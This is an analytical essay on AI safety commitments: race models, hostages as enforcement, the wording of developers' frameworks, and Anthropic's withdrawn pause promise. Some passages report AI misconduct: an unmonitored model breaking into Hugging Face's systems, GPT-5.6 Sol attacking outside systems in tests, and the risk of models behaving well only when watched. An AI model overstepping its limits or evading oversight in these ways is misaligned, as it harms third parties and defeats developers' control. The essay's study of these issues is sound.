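In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race in which the danger threatens the racers themselves. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

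Suppose that no team knows how skilled it or anyone else is. A team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*µ* on average. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes disaster more likely, for an average loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety.

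With *µ* and *e* both at 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. If one of the five stopped competing and joined another team, as OpenAI's Charter says OpenAI would do in some circumstances, the risk would fall only to 75%. Halving the enmity, *e*, lowers the risk more, to 60% with five teams and to zero with two. So the danger of causing a disaster restrains a developer much less if its leaders think a rival's victory would be about as bad as the disaster.

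A narrow lead is especially dangerous in this model. When all teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, *e*. At an enmity of 1, a leader 0.5 ahead runs a 50% risk, and one only 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk.

The teams in this model choose once and can't respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed whenever they like while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race if the danger is low and slow to a safe pace if it is high. At levels in between, either outcome is possible, and the threat of a future race can help keep both firms slow.

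Racing may have to be quite dangerous before firms gain by slowing down. Suppose that two evenly matched firms can increase their profits by 20% a year by racing, and that safety research moves at half their racing speed. If they slow down to the pace of safety research, their profits grow by 10% a year. Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that the firms do better by slowing down together only if racing carries a risk of disaster of at least about 10% a year. The threshold is so high because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

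The two models have opposite implications for secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas imply that two teams run a 67% risk when they know each other's skill, compared with 50% when they know nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival finds out and responds. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to a crunch period that lasts for months, in which developers have time to react. Armstrong and colleagues' model may be a better guide to a final dash.

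Real people may not respond to danger as either model assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. An unsafe move took a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more at once, but it increased that player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Players often chose unsafe moves even when their risk could reach 90%, and the researchers found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90%.

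The researchers also found, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, that players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one and when they were falling behind. Losing some money in an experiment is very different from a catastrophe, so these results are weak evidence of how executives would treat a risk to their own lives. But they suggest that a developer's position in the race may affect its choices more than moderate changes in the danger do.

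*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises and punishments to a race between two developers. The race takes about 100 rounds and the prize is 10,000. Working safely costs 1 per round, while working unsafely costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast. The developers also divide market income of 4 per round in proportion to their speed. A developer that works unsafely may lose everything in a disaster. If the chance of a disaster is 50%, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

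| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Developer works safely | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer works unsafely | 76.2 | 38.5 |

With these parameters, when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, each developer does better by working unsafely, whatever its rival does. Yet both would do better if both worked safely than if neither did.

Han and colleagues then let developers agree beforehand to work safely, or openly refuse. In a simulated population of 100, developers tended to copy whichever strategies were doing well. Some promised falsely, while others kept their promises and punished partners that didn't. Punishment cut the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and reduced the punisher's own speed by 0.3. In the lower part of the range where interests conflict, these punishers came to dominate. When punishment slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some false promisers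 survived.

Punishment by an outside institution had similar effects. A penalty of 0.5 worked less well than a penalty of 1, which isn't surprising, since the smaller penalty only slows a cheat to the speed of a safe developer.

These results are encouraging for voluntary promises, but the model makes enforcement very easy. Punishers notice every breach, so *q* is effectively 1, and they can slow down a cheat directly, which no AI developer can do to another. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation instead, but that may deter little in a last round. Disasters in the model also hurt only the developer that took the risk. This is why Han and colleagues treat unsafe work as best for everyone when the chance of disaster is below a third, a conclusion that may suit a failed product but not a catastrophe that kills bystanders.

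### Hostages

A developer could also raise the penalty in advance by handing over something it will lose if it breaks its word. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983), the classic account of this, calls such things hostages, after the old practice of rulers sending relatives to live with an ally as security. Raub retells an example from the game theorist Thomas Schelling, in which a kidnapper wants to release a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, which gives the kidnapper something to reveal if the prisoner talks.

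Williamson's main examples come from business. Suppose a supplier must spend $10 on equipment that is useless for any other customer, then another $30 to produce the goods. The customer will learn only later what the goods are worth to it, which could be anywhere from $0 to $100. If the customer can cancel for free, the supplier must charge $50 to break even, and the customer will cancel half the time. If the customer agrees to forfeit $10 when it cancels, the supplier can charge $40. By Williamson's formulas, the customer's average gain rises from $12.50 to $14.50, after subtracting what it forfeits, so it willingly offers the $10 as a hostage.

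A developer that wants people to trust its promise has a reason to post a hostage, meaning something it would lose if it broke the promise. The developer that couldn't earn $8 billion with a bare promise could earn it by posting a hostage that it values at more than the $6 billion cost of pausing. Raub's basic rule is that a hostage binds if it is worth more to the person who posts it than they would gain by cheating. If others may not detect the breach, the hostage must be larger. In the crunch column of the table, it would have to be worth 11.5, on top of the existing penalty of 1.

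A developer might place cash or shares with an independent trustee and lose them if an arbiter found that it had broken a stated promise. A deposit of $11.5 billion would be huge, but it is less than 2% of the valuation that Gallagher gives for OpenAI. The developer would have to hand over the deposit before the crunch began, because after that, a developer that meant to break its word would have no reason to pay.

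A hostage also supports a promise only if somebody is willing to take it when the promise is broken. Study notes on Williamson's article raise the objection that a threat to take it is credible only if carrying it out would be rational at that point. A government might well hesitate to take billions from its country's leading developer in the middle of a race. Making the forfeit automatic would help, but the arbiter would still have to be willing to rule that the developer had broken its promise.

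Conversely, whoever stands to collect may be too willing to do so. Williamson warned that the holder of a hostage might provoke a breach or exploit a technicality to keep it, and suggested offering a hostage that the holder would be less tempted to keep. A rival company that would receive the forfeited money would have a reason to allege a breach, so it would be better to send the money where neither the rivals nor the arbiter could benefit from it.

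Raub adds that people limit the value of a hostage if they could lose it through bad luck without having cheated. A developer may honestly misjudge a test or disagree in good faith about what it promised, so it will probably risk billions only on a promise that clearly states what would count as breaking it.

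## How the wording decides what counts as breaking a promise

Few AI developers have written safety promises clear enough for anyone to risk billions of dollars relying on them. When a developer seems to have broken a promise, the wording usually allowed what it did.

Suppose a developer writes, "If our tests show that a model can break into a bank's computers, we will stop training it within a week. We may revise this policy at any time, and we may depart from it if a rival is about to overtake us." The trigger is the test result, the required act is to stop training, and the deadline is a week. The developer is the judge, because it runs the tests. The second sentence contains a right of amendment, which lets the developer change the promise, and an escape clause, which lets it depart from the promise without changing it.

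Any of these parts could let the developer keep training a dangerous model. It could choose an easier test, or decide that a small bank doesn't count. It could stop the main training run and carry on with smaller ones. It could take months to decide what its results mean, since the week starts only when the tests "show" something. It could also revise the policy. Outsiders might be angry, but they would struggle to show that the developer had broken its promise.

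### Triggers and judges

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that it rated High for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing it without the safeguards that the framework requires against a model that deceives or sabotages its developer. OpenAI replied that a model rated High for cybersecurity needed those safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't, but it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

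The dispute is over how to read a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One column describes the danger from a High model and mentions long-range autonomy. The next column lists the required safeguards and doesn't make them conditional on that autonomy. The Midas Project's reading is therefore more natural. OpenAI's isn't absurd, though, because the safeguards exist to deal with the danger in the first column. OpenAI gave its narrower reading in the safety report it released with the model, so nobody outside the company could object before the release. It also told Nolan that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

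Those experts sit on an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees them. The group must judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI never specifies how sure it has to be, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

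OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in tests of whether people could trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals are only one of several layers of protection, so 91.5% may be good enough. But OpenAI's framework set no minimum refusal rate, so nobody could have called even 80% a breach.

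### Acts and deadlines

OpenAI's promise about Critical models sounds much firmer. It must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements and continued other work. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing met the requirements, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged its own safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later.

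OpenAI did pause, but the wording of its commitment left the extent of the pause almost entirely up to the company. A reader who took "halt further development" to mean that all work on the model would stop could feel misled. OpenAI has at least two answers. First, in early August it had not found that Astra had reached the Critical level, only failed to rule it out. Second, the framework requires OpenAI to have *specified* suitable safeguards, not to have built them, and OpenAI could say it had specified them by the time it confirmed the rating.

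OpenAI also wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached a Critical level. When Astra reached that level, the company's announcement still linked to the 2025 version. Because OpenAI had written "expect", this was a mistaken forecast rather than a broken promise.

A breach is easier to allege when the promise names a more specific act. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet new legal requirements. In it, the company promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the safety reports for GPT-6 Astra or for the two GPT-5.6 releases before it. Anyone can repeat that check in an afternoon, but nobody could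 check the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex that quickly. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law, and that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach. But a developer with two frameworks can report against the less demanding one, and according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

### Two kinds of escape clause

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals, did more than any other group to develop if-then commitments. It thought from the start that developers might need a way out of them, because it worried that careful developers would slow down while careless ones went ahead. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) therefore suggested an escape clause. A developer could keep making its models more capable if it believed that the risks from other developers doing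 the same were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to keep working with governments on immediate limits that would bind every developer.

The developer would also have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities explicitly that it was using the clause and that its scaling was "no longer safe". It would have to say that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate risk of catastrophe, and accept responsibility for going ahead.

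That would be an extraordinary admission for a company. In the condition for keeping a promise, it would raise *q*, the chance that others detect a departure, almost to 1. METR's list of people to tell doesn't include the general public, but a company with thousands of employees could hardly keep such an announcement private. But the developer decides when to use the clause, and the more damaging the admission would be, the more the developer gains from interpreting the triggers so that it never has to make one.

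OpenAI's escape clause, which it added in April 2025, works quite differently. It applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower its own safeguards in that area, provided that it

- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- acknowledges the change publicly, and
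- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to show this.

OpenAI's clause drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025). It is stricter than METR's in some respects, because it depends on something a rival has actually released and requires a public announcement. But a developer using METR's clause has to say that what it is doing is unsafe, while OpenAI would be saying that the change makes little difference. OpenAI's statement would be much easier for a company to make and hard for outsiders to disprove.

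The least careful developer could also set the standard. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards rate 2. If OpenAI judged that the extra risk was small compared with what the rival had already caused, it could go down to 3 and still be more protective. If the rival then dropped to 1, OpenAI could drop to 2.

OpenAI may not need the clause, because its Safety Advisory Group considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments" when deciding whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. This includes the safeguards other companies have used, so a rival's weak safeguards can affect the decision without any public acknowledgement.

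The competitor clause was still in force in September 2026, when OpenAI was rating Astra under the 2025 framework. The company had announced in August that it would revise the framework, but no new version seems to have replaced it since. OpenAI did not invoke the clause for Astra, arguing instead that the model's safeguards were good enough.

### Four frameworks compared

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published such policies. The table compares four of them. The Google DeepMind row draws mainly on the latest version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), while the Meta and xAI rows describe their 2025 policies.

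| Developer | Trigger | Required act | Judge | A way to loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High or Critical capability in one of three areas | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: halt development until it has specified safeguards | Internal group advises, leaders decide | Lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without them |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | "Critical" capability levels, and lower "tracked" levels | Assess and reduce the risk, with stronger measures at critical levels | Google's own governance bodies | Point to rivals: the February 2025 version made adoption partly dependent on theirs |
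| Meta (February 2025) | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Stop development | Meta's senior leaders | Argue that other tools already make the catastrophe possible |
| xAI (August 2025) | Scores on named tests, such as lying more than half the time on MASK | Do not deploy | xAI | Keep training, because the limit covers deployment |

xAI's trigger is the most exact of the four, but it is also very lenient, since a model that lies 49% of the time passes. A precise promise can still be a weak one.

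The word "uniquely" in Meta's threshold has an effect similar to that of OpenAI's competitor clause, but it applies earlier, when Meta decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. If a rival has already released a model that could help somebody cause a catastrophe, Meta could argue that its own model adds nothing unique. OpenAI avoided this problem in its biological weapons threshold by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. A rival's release in 2026 can't change that comparison, although it can change what OpenAI does once a model has crossed the threshold.

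### Google's pledge on weapons

A company that reserves the right to amend its promises can escape even one that has no triggering condition to dispute. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. It pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. People could argue about what counts as a weapon, but the pledge was unusually direct for a corporate promise.

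On 4 February 2025 Google published new AI principles that replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. Google DeepMind says it updated its Frontier Safety Framework to version 2.0 on the same day.

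Google could free itself from its pledge by amending it, without breaking it. It had said in 2018 that it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned, and it made the change in public. An employee who had stayed because of the pledge lost what they had relied on, but couldn't point to a day when Google did what it had promised not to do. A year later, Anthropic also used an amendment to withdraw its promise to pause.

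### Should developers be free to rewrite their promises?

Developers have a good argument for flexibility because they wrote their first thresholds before anyone had seen the models the thresholds would apply to. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers in it were theoretical. METR warned that same year that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new, and that tests might constantly raise false alarms. A developer that had to stop work at every false alarm would lose time without making anyone safer.

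Amendments can also make a framework stricter. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the April 2026 update added the tracked levels, so that the company assesses some risks earlier, and raised the security standard for models that people might misuse. In August 2026, OpenAI began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It did so after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that nobody had been monitoring that model, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. A developer that kept strictly to rules from 2023 would have continued to miss such dangers.

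The objection is that a promise its maker can rewrite at will only states what the maker currently intends. Contract lawyers similarly call a promise illusory if its maker remains free to decide whether to perform it. Letting developers freely amend if-then commitments also undermines one of the purposes of those commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls that the first goal was to make developers work urgently on safeguards, because they could not train the next model without them. If the developer can change the requirement instead, its staff have less reason to hurry.

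The objection is much stronger against loosening a promise than against tightening it, because nobody needs protection from a developer that decides to be more careful than it promised. A developer could therefore keep the right to tighten its rules at once, but give six months' notice before loosening them and keep models already in training under the stricter rule. METR asked for something similar in 2023, when it said that changes should not happen "in a rushed or opaque way". Six months would outlast many crunch periods, so the developer couldn't loosen a rule in time to affect a decision that it had to make within weeks.

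This might force the developer to leave a harmless model idle for months if a threshold turned out to be badly wrong. The developer could shorten the delay by letting an independent assessor approve an urgent correction. But a developer that won't accept any such limit should call its framework a plan rather than a commitment.

### Making a vague promise testable

OpenAI ended its September 2026 post about Astra by listing what it thought responsible development required, including "a willingness to slow down when those protections are not sufficient". It's hard to imagine any conduct that would clearly violate this. A testable version, with invented numbers, might read:

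> Every month, an outside evaluator that we have named in advance will test each model in training on 3,000 tasks that give it a chance to attack computer systems outside its assignment. If the model attempts even one such attack, we will stop all training of that model within 24 hours and announce this within seven days. We will resume only after the evaluator has repeated the test with new tasks and found no attempts. We may tighten this rule at any time. We will give six months' public notice before loosening it, and the looser rule will not apply to models already in training. If we continue training despite this rule, we will announce on the same day that our training is no longer safe.

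The strength of a promise to test a model for attacks on outside systems depends on how many tasks the test must include. If a model would attack an outside system once in every 1,000 tasks on average, a test with 100 tasks has only about a 10% chance of catching an attack. With 3,000 tasks, the chance is about 95%. A developer that promised only to "test for" such attacks could run the smaller test and truthfully report that it had found nothing.

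OpenAI has run a similar test, in which it gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of trials and Astra in none. Under the rewritten promise, a result like Sol's would have stopped training within a day, while Astra might have passed. The evaluator would still need tasks that models can't recognise as tests, since a model might otherwise behave well only when watched.

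## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its withdrawal

No developer has made a promise that exact, but Anthropic's original promise to pause named a trigger and the action it required, and it became the best-known commitment of its kind. It was part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) from September 2023 until 24 February 2026, when Anthropic published version 3.0 without it.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

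Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model that reached a stated capability needed the safeguards of the matching level. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had left the higher levels largely undefined because it hoped to know more by the time it needed them. In 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build more capable models outran its ability to meet the safety procedures.

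The promise always had an escape clause, which Anthropic later widened. Williams and Freund compare the two versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was so reckless that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 the clause, set out in a footnote, applied if any developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to act.

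Anthropic's employees often described the policy as if the escape clause didn't exist. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz's blog review of the change, reprints comments by Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger. Responding to a complaint that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger said the conditions were "very clear", quoted the promise, and called such complaints exceedingly lazy.

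Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, remembers even stronger statements. He says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens, and that some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

Habryka is a critic of Anthropic and is recalling private conversations, but Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, supports the general picture. Thomas wrote that the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound "much more ironclad" than they proved to be. Thomas thought this showed "pretty poor judgement", and admitted to being one of the employees who had acted poorly.

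### The earlier dispute about the frontier

Habryka had those conversations because he thought Anthropic had already broken a different promise. Ruby Bloom, another critic, says employees in 2022 justified working there by saying "Anthropic commits to not push the frontier". The idea was that Anthropic would study powerful models without building more capable ones than its rivals had, to avoid speeding up the race. Mowshowitz believed this too, and says others made major life decisions because of it. By early 2026 he thought Anthropic's models were clearly the frontier.

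Anthropic's defenders replied that the company had never made such a promise. ControlAI's list of inconsistent statements includes this one, but the public evidence for it is thin. Habryka concedes that most of the evidence is private, though he has written proof of what employees said about pausing. The philosopher Robert Long suggests that Anthropic's official position never strictly implied the promise, but that it was "a strong impression they gave off and benefited from".

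Long's description seems about right. Anthropic could have corrected the impression with one public sentence, and Mowshowitz has seen no sign that anyone there tried. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic has had to manage a tension for six years, because a leading company has more power to pull its rivals towards safer practices, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He added that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead. By this account, Anthropic was always willing to lead if the benefits were large enough, which is very different from what Bloom remembers hearing.

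The dispute matters here because the RSP replaced the earlier assurance as the answer to people who asked why a company that worried about AI should build it. They now heard that Anthropic had written down when it would stop.

### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy. The table draws on the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which still seems to be current.

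| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; a model's ability to copy itself and survive no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Drops the promise to define each level's tests before building models of the level below; splits the threshold for automating AI research in two |
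| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause; adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research; states that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
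| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the threshold for automated AI research; guarantees complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

(The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outsiders that helps to choose Anthropic's directors.)

Anthropic had loosened several requirements before version 3.0, sometimes shortly before they would have applied. In March 2025, two months before it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it dropped its promise to define tests in advance. In May, the month it activated those safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a comparison of the first two versions, points out that the 2024 policy covered only theft, whereas the 2023 policy had also covered the danger that a model might copy itself out of the company.

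Anthropic gave plausible reasons for these changes. It said, for instance, that so few employees could steal a model that excluding them hardly affected the risk. But a careful observer in 2025 already had grounds to doubt that Anthropic would still have a requirement in place when it became burdensome.

The company was stricter about small obligations. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic (2026) still lists these lapses on its page about the policy. The company was paying attention to its own wording when it reported a three-day delay, although it gave up very little by doing so.

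### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

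The company therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, saying of the latter, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two differ most on models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including a top-tier state or the developer's own chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends that the developer show that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself.

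Anthropic's own plans at that threshold are to

- run ambitious research projects on security,
- keep and analyse records of all critical development work,
- assess systematically whether its models behave as intended,
- get better than outside bug hunters at finding ways round its safeguards, and
- publish its findings with an outside review.

Anthropic could do all of this and still fall short of what it thinks safety requires.

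Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Suppose, on an invented scale, that adequate safeguards for a very capable model rate 8 out of 10 and Anthropic's current ones rate 5. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to reach 8 but could go lower if a rival was reckless. Under the new one, it starts at 5 and must go higher only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. In a crunch period, Anthropic is likely to be often unable to tell what its rivals are doing. The difference matters most then, because Anthropic falls back on the starting point.

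An appendix sets out the commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong safety case. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and Anthropic can't match them. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it, but won't necessarily delay.

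If one careless rival is close behind, neither of the first two commitments applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is safe. The promise to delay therefore does not apply in the kind of race where people most wanted it.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a promise to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with dates. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic publicly grades its progress and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. By 2 April it had reported two goals complete. It had launched its security research projects, which isn't much of an achievement even within weeks, and had written an internal report on how different rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards.

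Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) record a later and more impressive result from October, when the company finished an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early. The system was meant to match or beat the combined efforts of hundreds of outside bug hunters, though Anthropic itself judged whether it did. In the October roadmap, Anthropic also plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

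Risk Reports are the more substantial replacement. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. If it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, it must say so, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the existing danger, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These rules keep some of the candour that METR had wanted from a developer using an escape clause, but they don't require a pause.

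The policy does not guarantee that the reports will be good, but Anthropic has not treated them as a formality so far. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 60 pages on whether its models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. Williams and Freund consider the reports a real gain, especially their coverage of internal models. But they object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and decides what to leave out of the public versions, and that outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

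The rewrite also removed references to cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as a capability to investigate but not as a formal threshold. Anthropic gave no explanation. Two months later it restricted access to Claude Mythos because of the model's skill at finding security holes. Anthropic was evidently willing to hold back a model without the RSP requiring it to.

### The threshold that arrived early

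Since February, Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for when AI dramatically accelerates AI research. In version 3.0, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the threshold was met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI was plausibly responsible for doubling the rate of progress.

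Version 3.4 changed the threshold so that progress must be double its historical pace, as well as double what it would have been without AI's help. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, so the effective scale of its models grows ninefold. Doubling that pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year, since two years of ninefold growth multiply together. If ninefold was the fastest pace before AI began to help, and growth would since have slowed to threefold without AI, then AI that keeps growth at ninefold makes progress twice as fast as it would otherwise have been. This could have counted as crossing the threshold under version 3.1, but it doesn't under version 3.4, because growth would have to be 81-fold.

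Anthropic said it wanted to detect the beginning of runaway self-improvement, which is different from a steady pace of progress. This is a sensible reason for narrowing the threshold, and Anthropic soon declared that it had met the narrower version, so the suspicion that would normally attach to narrowing a threshold as it approaches seems misplaced here. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes two amendments to the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. In the first, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the second, on 10 November, it wrote that it had met it, judging by its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". It did not think that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

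The version 3.0 threshold was close to what the old policy called AI R&D-5, which people generally took to require protection against state-backed thieves. When Anthropic dropped its promise in February, its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing thresholds like this within two years. They declared this one met less than nine months later. The old promise might not have forced a pause in November, because it applied to existing models and Anthropic was partly judging future ones. But the company would have been very close to having to choose between pausing and using its escape clause.

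### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he argues that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted such policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says none of this needed an unbreakable promise, because companies would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own standards.

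Karnofsky's account of his own aims is believable, and even Habryka agrees that he had been consistent about them. But his aims are weak evidence of what Anthropic promised, because he didn't work there at the time and the company's text included an explicit commitment to pause. Karnofsky wishes the first version hadn't given such a strong impression of being a unilateral commitment.

He also argues that Anthropic could not have met the higher security standards in time. He saw no plausible way to protect its models from state-backed theft within two years without pausing, perhaps for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Both he and Anthropic cite a report by the research organisation RAND, which described its highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible".

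The RAND finding supports this less than it seems to, because Anthropic itself recommends roughly SL4 for the industry, the level below. More importantly, a promise to pause if safeguards aren't ready is meant for the case in which they aren't, so the difficulty of meeting the standards justifies dropping the promise only if pausing would itself be a mistake.

Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, and that in the political climate of early 2026 it would "simply make us look deluded and over-alarmist". He adds that a company on course to win a race is in a better position to propose a draw than one that has dropped out. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues gives him some support, since in it one team's withdrawal barely lowers the risk of disaster. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause might be right in some situations,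 and has a private document on when, but he has little confidence that anyone could write a good rule for it in advance.

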